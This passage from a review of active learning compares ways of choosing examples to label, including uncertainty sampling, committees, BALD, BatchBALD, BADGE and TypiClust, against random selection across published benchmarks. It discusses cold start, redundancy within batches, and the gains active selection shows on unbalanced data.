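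The mismatched version was usually worse, because examples that are hard to classify with a straight boundary are often not hard with a curved one. On the Banana dataset, it had the lowest average accuracy of all the strategies, 80.5%, compared with 89.3% for random selection. Lu and colleagues found matched models better on 22 of their 26 datasets, although a mismatch helped slightly in some cases, perhaps by producing a more varied sample.

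The mismatch also explained why two earlier benchmarks disagreed. One had recommended uncertainty sampling, while the other, by Zhan and colleagues (2021), had ranked it below a more elaborate method. Lu and colleagues found that Zhan's group had used logistic regression to choose examples for an SVM and had made a mistake in preparing its data that affected the random baseline. Lu's results for random selection differed significantly from Zhan's on 13 of the 26 datasets.

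### Smaller datasets and simpler models

Lu and colleagues compared 17 strategies on those 26 two-class datasets. Each run began with 20 randomly chosen labeled examples and continued until the whole pool was labeled. They repeated the experiment 100 times on small datasets and 10 times on large ones, and scored each strategy by its average accuracy over the learning curve.

Ten of the 17 strategies showed no significant advantage over random selection on most datasets, and several of those ten were among the most complicated. Plain uncertainty sampling with a matched model had the highest average accuracy on 18 of the 26 datasets. Query by committee, the disagreement method from 1992, was one of the seven strategies that did better than the rest, but uncertainty sampling had a better average rank on 24 datasets. The model trained on the labels was an SVM, which is much simpler than a deep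 network, so these results are only indirect evidence about deep ensembles.

Even the best strategy on each dataset beat random selection only slightly, by a median of about 0.9 points and at most 3.0. These figures overstate what a user could expect, since nobody knows in advance which of the 17 strategies will do best on a new dataset. But they are also averages that include the end of the learning curve, where every strategy has labelled the same examples and must reach the same accuracy, so they understate the gains in the middle.

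Lu and colleagues also searched for better sequences of examples by checking each choice against the test data, which a real user couldn't do. On the Sonar dataset, this search reached an average accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 77.6% for the best real strategy and 74.6% for random selection. Part of the search's advantage comes from fitting the test data, so a strategy without access to that data couldn't achieve all of it.

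Two years later, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, ran a much larger experiment. They suspected that researchers kept contradicting one another because each study fixed a few arbitrary settings, such as the batch size or the type of model. Their grid varied these settings together:

- 92 datasets, with 100 to 20,000 examples each
- 28 implementations of selection strategies, including several versions of the same strategy from different software packages
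- six batch sizes, from 1 to 100
- three models (a small neural network, an SVM and a random forest, which combines many decision trees)
- 100 combinations of starting set and test set for each dataset

This makes more than 4.6 million combinations, which took about 3.6 million hours of processor time.

In Gonsior and colleagues' overall ranking, only margin-based strategies beat random selection. On most datasets the strategies differed by less than one percent, and none did well on all of them. The study tested two versions of real committees. The one that counts votes came close behind the margin strategies, but the one that measures the members' average divergence, which amounts to BALD, did much worse.

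The ranking is somewhat unfair to slow methods. Gonsior and colleagues stopped any strategy that took more than five minutes per round, and they scored missing results and crashes as zero. Committees are slower than single models, so these rules could explain some of their poor ranking. On a faster computer, committees might have a small advantage over random selection that this ranking doesn't show.

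The grid also shows how easily a small study can mislead. Gonsior and colleagues ranked the strategies on random subsets of their combinations and compared each ranking with the one from the full grid. With fewer than about 2,000 combinations, the agreement varied widely between subsets. With 4,000 or more, which is larger than many published comparisons, the correlation was almost always above 80%.

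Starting sets and test splits barely changed the overall ranking, although starting sets had a large effect in the retest by Munjal and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the luck of individual starting sets averages out over 92 datasets but not over one or two.

Software details had a large effect on the results. Two implementations of the same strategy, QUIRE, gave results with a correlation of only 44.5%. Even two implementations of random selection had a correlation of just 78.5%, although both ended up labelling the same examples. The researchers think the order in which the examples arrived made the difference. If two versions of random selection can differ this much, a small advantage for an active strategy in one software package is weak evidence that the strategy itself is better.

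### Measuring the gain with one number

Most studies report a model's accuracy after a fixed number of labels. The comparison between methods then depends heavily on when the experiment stops, since methods differ most in the middle of the learning curve and reach similar accuracy by the end. *The Speed-up Factor* (Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag, 2026) reviewed papers from major AI conferences between 2017 and 2024 and found 306 that tested a selection method. Of these, 169 compared accuracy at a fixed number of labels, and only 26 compared the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy. Only 241 of the 306 included random selection as a baseline.

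Kath and colleagues propose a single number for the whole learning curve, the share of random selection's labels that a method needs to reach the same accuracy:

$$S = \frac{x_{\text{active}}}{x_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $x$ is the number of labels added after the starting set. Despite the name, a smaller speed-up factor is better. A value of 0.7 means the method needs 30% fewer labels than random selection, and 1.1 means it needs 10% more.

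Learning curves are noisy, so they fit a smooth curve to each method's results and compare the fitted curves. One of the two shapes they use is

$$\hat p(x) = a_\infty\left(1 - e^{\,a_0 - x/b}\right)$$

The ceiling $a_\infty$ is the accuracy with the whole pool labelled, and $a_0$ sets the starting accuracy. Both are the same for every method, so methods differ only in $b$, which determines how many labels it takes for the curve to rise. Accuracy therefore depends only on $x/b$, and two methods have equal accuracy when $x_{\text{active}}/b_{\text{active}} = x_{\text{random}}/b_{\text{random}}$. The speed-up factor is $b_{\text{active}}/b_{\text{random}}$.

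For example, suppose the ceiling is 0.9, $a_0$ is −0.2, and $b$ is 600 for random selection and 150 for an active method. With 300 added labels, random selection reaches an accuracy of about 45%. The active method reaches the same accuracy with 75 added labels, so the speed-up factor is 0.25. This ratio is the same at every accuracy.

This works only if both strategies start at the same accuracy and reach the same ceiling. If the pool is finite, they should reach the same ceiling, because once every example is labelled, both strategies train the same model on the same data. The ceilings can differ when new data keeps arriving, because there is no fixed pool to finish labelling.

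The condition also fails if one strategy trains an ensemble and the other a single network, because the ensemble usually has a higher maximum accuracy. Kath and colleagues require the same dataset, model and training procedure for both strategies. By that rule, the Bosch study's 47% saving at 85% accuracy isn't a valid measure of the effect of selection, but the 27% saving between two ensembles is.

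The method also assumes that the ratio stays roughly constant as accuracy rises, and that accuracy keeps increasing with more labels. The Bosch results for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 are a rough check on the first assumption. Excluding the 500 starting labels, the ensemble needed 76% of random selection's labels to reach 80% accuracy, 72% to reach 85%, and 70% to reach 87.5%. The ratio falls slightly, but about 0.73 fits all three quite well. It can't stay constant until the pool runs out, because by then both strategies have used every label and the ratio must be 1.

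Kath and colleagues tested the speed-up factor on four datasets covering speech, images, news articles and numerical features, with up to 30 random seeds per experiment. The methods included BALD, estimated by Monte Carlo sampling, but no actual ensemble. The speed-up factor changed less than the other measures when they varied the stopping point. On one set of news articles, once the curves had flattened, comparing final accuracies led to conflicting conclusions about which strategy was better, while using the speed-up factor led to a consistent one.

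In one of the paper's image experiments, the factor was above 1, so uncertainty sampling, a popular strategy, needed more labels than random selection. The paper's purpose was to test the measure, not to rank methods.

The factor can be stable without being reliable. Kath and colleagues advise against using it when the learning curve is very uneven, or when the model has covered less than about 20% to 30% of the distance from its starting accuracy to its ceiling. Below that range, random variation dominates the fitted curves. The factor also doesn't remove the noise between runs that Werner and colleagues measured, so a value of 0.95 from three runs could easily become 1.05 with three others.

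## Why does disagreement choose badly when labels are few or batches are large?

Disagreement is worst at choosing examples early in the learning curve, where Kath and colleagues advise against using their measure. Researchers call this problem cold start. With a small starting set, active selection often does no better than random selection, and sometimes does worse. In large batches, the problem is that many of the examples can be near-copies of each other.

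### How a small starting set spoils the scores

Suppose five networks train on 20 photographs from CIFAR-10, two from each class. A large network can fit 20 images perfectly in many ways, and its random starting weights determine which one it ends up with. The five networks will agree on the images they trained on and give largely arbitrary answers on the rest of the pool.

In the extreme case, the five models guess at random among ten classes. All five votes then differ on about 30% of the images, giving the highest possible variation ratio, 0.8. On another 61%, the largest group has two votes and the ratio is 0.6. In a pool of 50,000, roughly 15,000 images therefore tie for the highest ratio, so choosing 20 of them amounts to random selection but requires training five models.

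BALD doesn't solve this, because after 20 labels its score is high for most of the pool. These high scores may be accurate, since the networks have learned almost nothing yet, but they give no reason to label one image before another.

Real committees do somewhat better than guessing, and this can make their selection worse than random because the networks first come to agree on images that resemble the labelled ones. A small random sample comes mostly from the crowded parts of the data, so the remaining disagreement falls largely on unusual images, such as a bird photographed from an odd angle. Labelling these images helps the networks classify few others, and the next committee trains on a set that contains too many unusual images. The networks can also share a mistake, as in Dasgupta's example of four groups.

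One recent result fits the idea that early scores carry little information. *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (Mohan, Manjunath and colleagues, 2026) used an untrained network with random weights to choose the first images, and reports results comparable to methods that first train a model on a starting set. If an untrained network chooses about as well as a trained one, the training probably added little to the first choice. But matching other active methods does not show that the approach beats random selection.

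### Tests with small budgets

In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) tested several selection methods with large and small budgets. One was the committee from the Bosch study, in which five networks score images by variation ratio. They used the committee only to choose images and reported the accuracy of a single network. Their small-budget test on CIFAR-10 started with 250 labels and added 250 per round up to 2,000. On CIFAR-100 they started with 500 and went up to 4,000.

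In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, no method consistently beat random selection. With ordinary training, only the committee beat it, and only marginally. They ran the committee just twice because it required so much computation, so its small lead is weak evidence of a gain.

They also tried semi-supervised learning, which trains the model on the unlabelled pool as well as the labelled images. Their version trains the network to give the same prediction before and after an image is distorted, which requires no label. With 5,000 randomly chosen labels, it almost matched the accuracy of ordinary networks trained on 20,000 actively chosen ones. Pool-based active learning already starts with the unlabelled images, so this gain requires no extra labels. When Mittal and colleagues combined semi-supervised learning with active selection at small budgets, no selection method beat random selection,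 and some did considerably worse.

They suspected that sampling bias did more damage than the interesting images did good, but described this explanation as speculation.

The number of labels needed to get past cold start varies by dataset. The Bosch committee started with only two MNIST images per class and still beat random selection, presumably because a network learns something useful about digits from very few examples. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, which may partly explain why the ensemble Munjal and colleagues tested did slightly worse than random selection on CIFAR-100.

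### Typical examples first

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that small and large budgets need opposite strategies. The model should train on typical examples first, and on examples it is uncertain about only once it has more labels. They derive this from a simple theoretical setting in which the data fall into an easy region and a hard region, and the learner handles each separately.

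In their example, 80% of the data are in the easy region, and the hard region needs ten times as many labels to reach the same error. With $m_1$ labels in the easy region and $m_2$ in the hard one, the total error is

$$E = 0.8\,e^{-m_1} + 0.2\,e^{-0.1\,m_2}$$

Random selection divides $m$ labels in proportion to the data, so $m_1 = 0.8m$ and $m_2 = 0.2m$. A little extra labelling then reduces the error at a rate of $0.8\,e^{-0.8m}$ in the easy region and $0.02\,e^{-0.02m}$ in the hard region. At $m = 1$ these rates are 0.36 and 0.02, so the next label should go to the easy region. At $m = 10$ they are 0.0003 and 0.016, so the next label should go to the hard region, where it reduces the error about 60 times as fast. The switch comes at roughly $m = 4.7$, where $m$ is in arbitrary units and not a number of images.

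Hacohen and colleagues prove that a switch of this kind occurs whenever the error falls fast enough, for example exponentially. The easy region must also hold enough of the data. In the example, if it held less than about 9%, the hard region should be labeled first. The model also assumes that a label in one region does not reduce error in the other, which is unlikely to be strictly true of a neural network that uses the same weights for every image.

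To apply the idea, they needed a way to find typical images without a trained classifier. Their method, TypiClust, works in three steps.

1. A network learns to represent images from the unlabelled pool alone, so that similar images end up close together.
2. A clustering algorithm divides the pool into as many clusters as there will be labelled images after the round.
3. From the largest clusters without a label, the method takes the most typical image in each, meaning the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

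With one or five labels per class in each round, TypiClust beat random selection by a large margin on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The other active methods, including BALD and dropout, matched random selection or did worse. Accuracy dropped when Hacohen and colleagues removed either part of TypiClust, by taking random images from the clusters or by taking typical images without clustering. With semi-supervised training and ten labelled CIFAR-10 images, one per class on average, TypiClust reached 93.2% accuracy, which the paper reports as a 39.4% improvement over random selection.

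These results don't show whether uncertainty failed because uncertain images are the wrong ones to label or because a network trained on ten images can't identify them. Hacohen and colleagues tested this by training an "oracle" network on all of CIFAR-10, with every label, and using its uncertainty to choose images for a new network that started with ten. The new network did even worse than with ordinary uncertainty methods, though the same oracle worked well at large budgets. The researchers suggest that ordinary methods do less harm at small budgets because their unreliable scores make them behave more like random selection.

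The oracle test is good evidence that difficult images make poor first examples, but it doesn't prove that disagreement chooses badly. The oracle's uncertainty indicates which images remain hard after 50,000 labels. A committee's disagreement is supposed to indicate what a model with ten labels hasn't learned, which would include many ordinary images. A perfect committee might therefore do better than the oracle, though nobody can build one from ten labels.

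The other half of the claim, that unusual examples suit large budgets, also has some support. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), a follow-up paper, reversed TypiClust to pick the most atypical images. The reversed version beat random selection at large budgets but wasn't competitive with the better methods.

### One method for every budget

To follow this advice, a user has to know whether their budget counts as small, which depends on the data and the model. The 2023 follow-up proposed the SelectAL algorithm to decide this. In *Uncertainty Herding*, Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) tried to replicate SelectAL without the original code, and got inconsistent estimates and much worse performance than originally reported. They also object that it needs many rounds of retraining and a sizeable held-out set of labels, which small budgets don't provide.

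Their alternative is a single score that shifts gradually from typical examples to uncertain ones. For a set $S$ of labelled examples and a pool of $N$ examples, the score is

$$\text{UC}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} U(x_n)\,\max_{x' \in S} k_\sigma(x_n, x')$$

Here $U(x_n)$ is the model's uncertainty about example $x_n$, and $k_\sigma$ is a similarity between 0 and 1 that falls with distance at a rate set by the radius $\sigma$. A labelled example covers its neighbours, and covering uncertain ones counts for more. The algorithm repeatedly adds the example that most increases the total.

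Suppose the pool contains 100 similar images, each with uncertainty 0.5, and one outlier with uncertainty 1. With a wide radius, labelling one of the similar images covers all 100 and adds about 50 to the sum, while labelling the outlier adds 1. With a radius near zero, each image covers only itself, so one of the similar images adds only 0.5 and the method picks the outlier. Shrinking the radius therefore turns the method into ordinary uncertainty sampling. Bae and colleagues set the radius to the smallest distance between any two labelled examples, which shrinks as labels accumulate.

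Networks trained on few labels tend to be overconfident, so the method also adjusts the uncertainties. It divides the networks' raw outputs by a number called the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out labelled examples. When the model is poor, the best temperature is usually high, which makes all the uncertainties nearly equal, so the score depends almost entirely on coverage. With ten labels, the held-out set is tiny, so the chosen temperature must be noisy at first.

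Bae and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best alternatives in essentially all their tests, which included CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With a fixed radius and temperature, it lost to a pure coverage method at small budgets and to uncertainty sampling at large ones, so its performance depends on adjusting them automatically. It avoids most of the damage from cold start by giving uncertainty almost no weight until the model has improved, and TypiClust avoids it by not using uncertainty at all. The results for both methods are evidence that careful selection can beat random selection when labels are few, but neither shows that selecting by disagreement can.

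Tron, Celisse and colleagues (2026) agree in *k-Volume* that no single kind of strategy works best everywhere, but their method is nearly the opposite of TypiClust. It picks examples at random, with a higher probability for those whose nearest neighbours are far away, so it samples sparse regions more heavily than random selection does. They report that it was always among the best methods they tested and beat TypiClust on several real datasets. If that holds up, spreading the labels widely may matter more at the start than choosing the most typical example in each area.

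### Near-copies in one batch

Even a well-trained committee can waste labels when it chooses many at once. Suppose a pool of street photographs contains 30 frames of the same unusual truck, taken a second apart. If the committee disagrees about one frame, it will disagree about all of them, and a rule that takes the 30 highest scores may fill the whole batch with the truck. After a few of those labels, the committee would have learned most of what it could from all 30, but it doesn't retrain until the batch is complete.

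*BatchBALD* deals with this by scoring the batch as a whole. Ordinary BALD adds up the information that each label carries about the model, so it counts shared information more than once. The batch version calculates how much all the labels together would reveal:

$$\text{BatchBALD} = H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t(y_i)$$

The first term is the joint entropy of the $b$ labels under the whole committee's predictions. The second is the entropy of each member's own predictions, averaged over the committee and summed over the batch. The entropies add across the batch because, for any one member, the labels are independent.

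For example, the five-member committee gave input B probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so one copy of B scores 0.51 bits. Two copies have four possible pairs of labels, and their joint entropy depends on the probability the committee assigns to each pair.

| Labels of the two copies | Members at 0.9 (three) | Members at 0.1 (two) | Committee average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, class 1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
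| Class 1, class 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Class 2, class 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Class 2, class 2 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The entropy of the last column is 1.66 bits. Subtracting the members' own entropy, 0.47 bits for each copy, leaves 0.72 bits for the pair. Ordinary BALD would score the pair at 1.02 bits, about 40% too high. The second copy adds only 0.21 bits because the first label is already strong evidence about which group of members is right. If that label is class 1, the combined weight of the three members that gave class 1 a probability of 0.9 rises from 60% to 93%.

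An unrelated input with a score of 0.3 would therefore be a better second choice than the copy, although ordinary BALD ranks it lower. BALD's overcounting grows with the batch. Ten copies have a summed score of 5.1 bits, but no number of copies can provide more than 0.97 bits, the information needed to tell the two groups of members apart. Even this calculation slightly overstates the copies' value, because it treats their labels as separate noisy draws, whereas a person shown the same picture twice will usually give the same answer.

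### What BatchBALD gains and costs

Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one greedily. It starts with the example that has the highest BALD score, then repeatedly adds whichever example raises the batch's joint score most. The resulting batch always scores at least 63% as high as the best possible batch.

The joint entropy takes the most computation, because ten examples with ten classes have ten billion possible label combinations. *BatchBALD* enumerates the combinations for roughly the first four examples, then estimates the entropy from 10,000 sampled combinations. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents an approximation for larger batches that needs less computation and is intended to give similar quality.

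All the experiments used Monte Carlo dropout committees and six trials. To test the effect of redundancy, the researchers included every MNIST digit three times with slight noise. With batches of ten, the variation ratio only matched random selection and ordinary BALD did worse, while BatchBALD kept its advantage. Because the dataset was built to be redundant, the result shows that BatchBALD works in that case but not how often the case arises in practice.

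On ordinary MNIST, also with batches of ten, BatchBALD reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labels, 20% fewer than the 250 BALD needed. BatchBALD was nearly as accurate as choosing one digit at a time, and its total running time was only slightly longer than BALD's with the same batch size. Increasing the batch size to 40 made BALD much worse but BatchBALD only slightly worse. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset of photographs, a pretrained network reached 59% accuracy after 1,170 labels with BatchBALD, 12% fewer than the 1,330 it needed with BALD.

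The EMNIST experiment, on 47 classes of handwritten letters and digits, also bears on cold start. It used no starting set, so an untrained network chose the first five images. BatchBALD consistently beat random selection and BALD never did, so some of what looks like cold start may be redundancy. A poor model that fills its batch with similar images can miss whole classes, and BatchBALD's labels did cover the classes more evenly. However, this is only one dataset of simple images, and BatchBALD's joint score still comes from the same unreliable committee.

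Committee size also limits the score, which measures how much the labels would reveal about which member is right. Identifying one of five members takes only 2.32 bits, and five inputs that score 0.51 bits each already add up to more than that. After a handful of examples, a five-network committee therefore has almost no information left for ranking the rest of the batch. BatchBALD used committees of 10 to 100 members, which takes little extra computation with dropout but a great deal with separately trained networks.

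### BADGE

Ash and colleagues took a different approach in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019), which introduced a method called BADGE. It needs only one network. For each unlabelled example, BADGE pretends that the network's most likely class is the correct label and calculates the gradient, the change to the weights that training on that label would call for. It uses only the last layer, where the part of the gradient for class $i$ is

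$$g_i = (p_i - \mathbb{1}[\hat y = i])\,h$$

as *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) explains. Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$, $\hat y$ is the most likely class, the indicator equals 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and $h$ is the network's internal description of the example.

With two classes, a confident prediction of 0.9 multiplies $h$ by −0.1 and 0.1. A prediction of 0.55 multiplies it by −0.45 and 0.45, which makes the gradient 4.5 times as long. The gradient's length therefore reflects uncertainty, and its direction reflects what the example looks like.

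BADGE then selects the batch with k-means++, which picks points one at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest point already picked. Two copies of an image have the same gradient, so once BADGE has picked one, it cannot pick the other. The gradients of confident examples all lie close together near zero, so BADGE rarely picks more than a few of them.

BADGE removes exact copies with little extra computation and has no setting to tune, which matters because users have no spare labels for tuning. But a single network can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. On input A, where all five members predict 0.55 because the label itself is noisy, the gradient is long, so BADGE treats the input as valuable. BADGE also doesn't solve cold start, since both the pretended label and the probabilities come from the poorly trained network. In the small-budget tests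 by Hacohen and colleagues, it was among the methods that did no better than random selection.

### Simulating the missing labels

Choosing one example at a time avoids redundancy because the model updates after every label. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (Hu and Mussmann, 2025) describes a method that imitates this without asking for labels in between. The method picks one example, guesses its label by sampling from the model's predictions, updates the model as if the guess were true, and picks the next example. It does this for ten sets of guesses in parallel and averages their scores. When the batch is full, it discards the guesses and asks people for the real labels.

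They combined this with EPIG, a score that measures how much a label would improve predictions on the data that matter. The tests covered 11 tabular, text and image datasets, with batches of 10 or 20 and starting sets of 20 or 100. The classifier was a Bayesian linear model on features from large pretrained networks.

The table summarizes two separate comparisons. The net score adds up how often a method significantly beat each of the others and subtracts how often it lost. It can range from −10 to 10 in the comparison of Bayesian methods and from −7 to 7 in the other. The last column gives the share of cases in which the method lost to its most successful rival.

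| Comparison | Method | Net score | Worst loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian methods | BALD, highest scores | −5.34 | 74% |
| Bayesian methods | BatchBALD (batches of 10 only) | −2.71 | 65% |
| Bayesian methods | BALD with random noise added to the scores | −0.14 | 52% |
| Bayesian methods | EPIG, highest scores | +1.77 | 47% |
| Bayesian methods | EPIG with simulated labels | +5.29 | 1% |
| Simpler methods | Random selection | −1.08 | 62% |
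| Simpler methods | BADGE | −0.95 | 62% |
| Simpler methods | Uncertainty sampling | +1.56 | 26% |
| Simpler methods | EPIG with simulated labels | +3.04 | 15% |

Choosing the points with the highest BALD scores, as many early studies did, was the worst of the Bayesian methods. BatchBALD did better, but with batches of 20 it was so slow that Hu and Mussmann stopped it before it had chosen a batch. Adding random noise to BALD's scores helped more than BatchBALD did, with almost no extra computation. Noise breaks up groups of near-copies, so it seems to remove much of the redundancy. Replacing BALD with EPIG helped even more, without any step to avoid near-copies, which suggests that redundancy was only part of BALD's problem.

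Plain uncertainty sampling did well against random selection in these tests, while BADGE's net score was almost the same as random selection's. Two aspects of the tests probably favoured active selection. Hu and Mussmann turned the image and text datasets into problems of finding one class among all the others, which made that class rare, like the diseased eyes in the Bosch study. The classifier also started with pretrained features that described the data well, which makes cold start milder than for a network trained from scratch.

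Simulated labels come closest to removing the redundancy. In a separate test, batches of 20 chosen this way mostly matched choosing one example at a time. But a batch of 20 with ten sets of simulated labels requires 200 model updates, which is practical for a linear model on fixed features, where each update adds a single example. Retraining a committee of five deep networks from scratch at each update would take 1,000 training runs per round, compared with five in the Bosch study.

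## In which settings does active selection beat random selection?

In Hu and Mussmann's tests, one class was rare and the classifier started from pretrained features. Both conditions probably helped active selection, and neither is unusual outside benchmark collections. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) varied both across five image datasets in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, so their results are a good guide to where active selection is likely to beat random selection.

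### Five datasets, three budgets

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets have the same number of images in every class. CIFAR-10 LT is a thinned-out version of CIFAR-10 with 4,500 airplanes but only 90 trucks. ISIC-2019 and MIO-TCD are naturally unbalanced. ISIC-2019 contains 25,331 images of skin lesions in eight classes, and MIO-TCD contains 519,164 traffic images, half of them cars, in 11 classes. Lüth and colleagues developed their procedure on the three CIFAR datasets before applying it to the skin and traffic images, as someone with a new task would have to.

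Each dataset was tested with small, medium and large labeling budgets. The starting set and each batch contained 5, 25 or 100 labels per class, respectively (fewer for CIFAR-100 at the larger budgets), and the CIFAR-10 runs ended at 500, 2,500 and 10,000 labels. A ResNet-18 was trained from scratch in every round, and each experiment ran with three random seeds. The experiments compared random selection, entropy, the core-set method, BADGE and BALD.

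BALD's committee consisted of 50 dropout passes through one network, so the study didn't test a true ensemble. Dropout was applied only to the layer before the classification head, so the members' predictions could differ only slightly.

Before each experiment, Lüth and colleagues tuned three training settings (learning rate, weight decay and image distortions) once, on the starting set. Their network reached about 44% accuracy with 200 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 labels. In an earlier study by Bengar and colleagues, the same type of network needed 1,000 labels to reach that accuracy. Tuning therefore reduced the number of labels needed by about 80%, while selecting images with an ensemble reduced it by about 25% in the Bosch study.

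The tuning needs labels too. The validation set was five times the size of the starting set, so the smallest CIFAR-10 experiment used 250 validation labels on top of its 500 training labels. Random selection had the same extra labels, so the comparison is fair, but someone with only 500 labels in total couldn't copy the setup. Lüth and colleagues acknowledge that their validation sets may be larger than is practical.

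Besides standard training, they also tried self-supervised pretraining, where the network first learns from the unlabelled pool, and semi-supervised training. On CIFAR-10 with the smallest budget, random selection's accuracy, averaged over the learning curve, was 47% with standard training, 81% after pretraining and 93% with semi-supervised training. The best selection rule added at most 1.7 points to any of these.

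The next table shows how much BADGE and BALD gained over random selection, in percentage points of average accuracy along the learning curve. Each figure is the mean over the three budgets. For the skin and traffic images, accuracy means balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class's images that the classifier recognizes, averaged over the classes.

| Dataset | Classes | BADGE, standard training | BALD, standard training | BADGE, pretrained | BALD, pretrained |
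|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | balanced | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | balanced | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 LT | unbalanced | +3.1 | +3.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| MIO-TCD | unbalanced | +2.3 | +2.8 | +2.0 | −7.1 |
| ISIC-2019 | unbalanced | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.4 | +2.9 |

With standard training, both rules gained less than a point over random selection on the balanced datasets and between 1.3 and 3.7 points on the unbalanced ones. Class balance predicts the size of the gain better than the choice of rule does. Each experiment was run only three times, and the standard deviation between runs on the unbalanced datasets was often a point or more, so half-point differences in the table could easily be noise.

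The −7.1 in the last column is far too large to be noise. On the traffic images, BALD with a pretrained network did worse than random selection at all three budgets, by 8.0, 3.8 and 9.3 points. It also did worse on CIFAR-100, where Lüth and colleagues tested whether large batches were the cause. With 1,500 labels, random selection reached 49.8% accuracy. BALD reached 46.0% when it chose 500 images at a time and 49.4% when it chose 50, so smaller batches brought it back to the level of random selection but not above it. Batch size made little difference to the other selection rules. Lüth and colleagues report no such test on the traffic images, so the cause of the larger shortfall there is unknown.

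In the main comparison, Lüth and colleagues call BADGE the most reliable rule and say it never did worse than random selection. Their significance tests are slightly less favourable to BADGE. Random selection never significantly beat it with pretrained networks, but occasionally did with standard training and more often with semi-supervised training. On CIFAR-100 with semi-supervised training and the smallest budget, random selection averaged 57.1%, BADGE 55.6% and the core-set method 52.2%.

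Lüth and colleagues found that semi-supervised training brought little or no improvement over standard training on the skin and traffic images, and took about 80 times as long. Mittal and colleagues had concluded from CIFAR experiments that semi-supervised training makes active learning largely unnecessary, but its large benefit on CIFAR may not carry over to the kind of data where active selection did best.

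### Why rare classes favour active selection

In the traffic images, cars make up 50% of the data and non-motorized vehicles 0.34%. A random sample of 550 images contains about 276 cars and two non-motorized vehicles. The network would learn almost nothing from another car, but a third non-motorized vehicle would increase the number of examples of that class by half. A selection rule that used even 5% of its labels on non-motorized vehicles would find 27 of them instead of two.

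This only matters if the user cares about the rare class. A network that never recognizes non-motorized vehicles loses a third of a percentage point in accuracy, but nine points in balanced accuracy, which counts each of the 11 classes equally. Lüth and colleagues therefore expect the largest benefit when a class matters more than its frequency suggests, as melanoma does among harmless moles.

Having rare classes in the data doesn't guarantee a gain, since BALD's worst result was on a very unbalanced dataset. The model also has to be uncertain about the rare examples. If its training data included no non-motorized vehicles and it classifies each one as a motorcycle with high confidence, an uncertainty rule will skip them all, as the learner did with the second group in Dasgupta's example.

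*On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) studied a far more extreme case. One of its tasks was to find duplicate questions on Quora. The pool was all possible pairs of the training questions, about 38 billion, of which roughly one in 300,000 was a duplicate. The original Quora dataset instead pairs questions on similar topics, so about half of its pairs are duplicates.

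Models trained on the original dataset scored well on test data of the same kind. One based on BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, reached 82.5% accuracy. When Mussmann and colleagues tested it on all pairs, its average precision, which is high when a model ranks real duplicates above everything else, was 2.4%. The model had trained only on pairs that were at least somewhat similar, so it made mistakes a person wouldn't, such as confidently matching a question about seasonal affective disorder with one about puberty.

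They then collected training data by uncertainty sampling. Scoring all 38 billion pairs in each round would have taken too long, so their model represented each question as a point in space, which let a nearest-neighbour search find the uncertain pairs directly. Average precision rose from 2.4% to 32.5% on this task, and from 2.4% to 20.1% on a second task, matching questions to sentences that answer them.

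The baseline was data that people had collected with a rule of thumb, so these numbers don't measure a gain over random selection. But random selection would have failed, because a random sample as large as the original training set, about 257,000 labelled pairs, would contain fewer than one duplicate on average. A model trained on it could learn only to answer "not a duplicate" every time.

Uncertainty sampling still needed a starting set of labels, which Mussmann and colleagues collected by a fixed rule because a random set would also have lacked duplicates. They assumed that any pair nobody had marked as a duplicate was a non-duplicate. When they checked 100 of the best model's apparent false alarms by hand, the assumed label was right for 72% of those drawn from similar pairs and 92% of those drawn from other pairs, so the scores are somewhat too low but not badly wrong.

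### When a person can find the rare regions

Active selection helps on unbalanced data mainly by finding rare examples, so its comparison with random selection changes if people can find those examples without a model. Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) tested this in *nnActive* on segmentation of three-dimensional medical scans, where an expert marks every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) that belongs to an organ or a tumour. Most of a scan is background, so many small blocks picked at random contain nothing else and teach the network very little.

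No hospital would have an expert label blocks chosen purely at random, because finding a kidney on a scan is quick and tracing its outline is slow. The researchers therefore added a stronger baseline, foreground-aware random selection. It simulates a person who picks one of the structures at random, looks for it in the scan and selects a block that contains it. A fixed share of the blocks comes from this procedure, which is as likely to pick a small structure as a large one.

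The study compared eight selection methods on four datasets, with three budgets per dataset, in more than 7,500 training runs. It is one of the few large comparisons that used a committee of separately trained networks. Each committee had five members, each trained on a different four-fifths of the labelled data.

All the active methods beat ordinary random selection, but none reliably beat foreground-aware random selection. The foreground-aware method gave about the same benefit through a simple instruction to the annotators, without repeatedly training five networks. If the experiment had included only ordinary random selection, ensemble-based active learning would have looked clearly successful. The result also depended on the task, including the number of structures and where they lie in the body.

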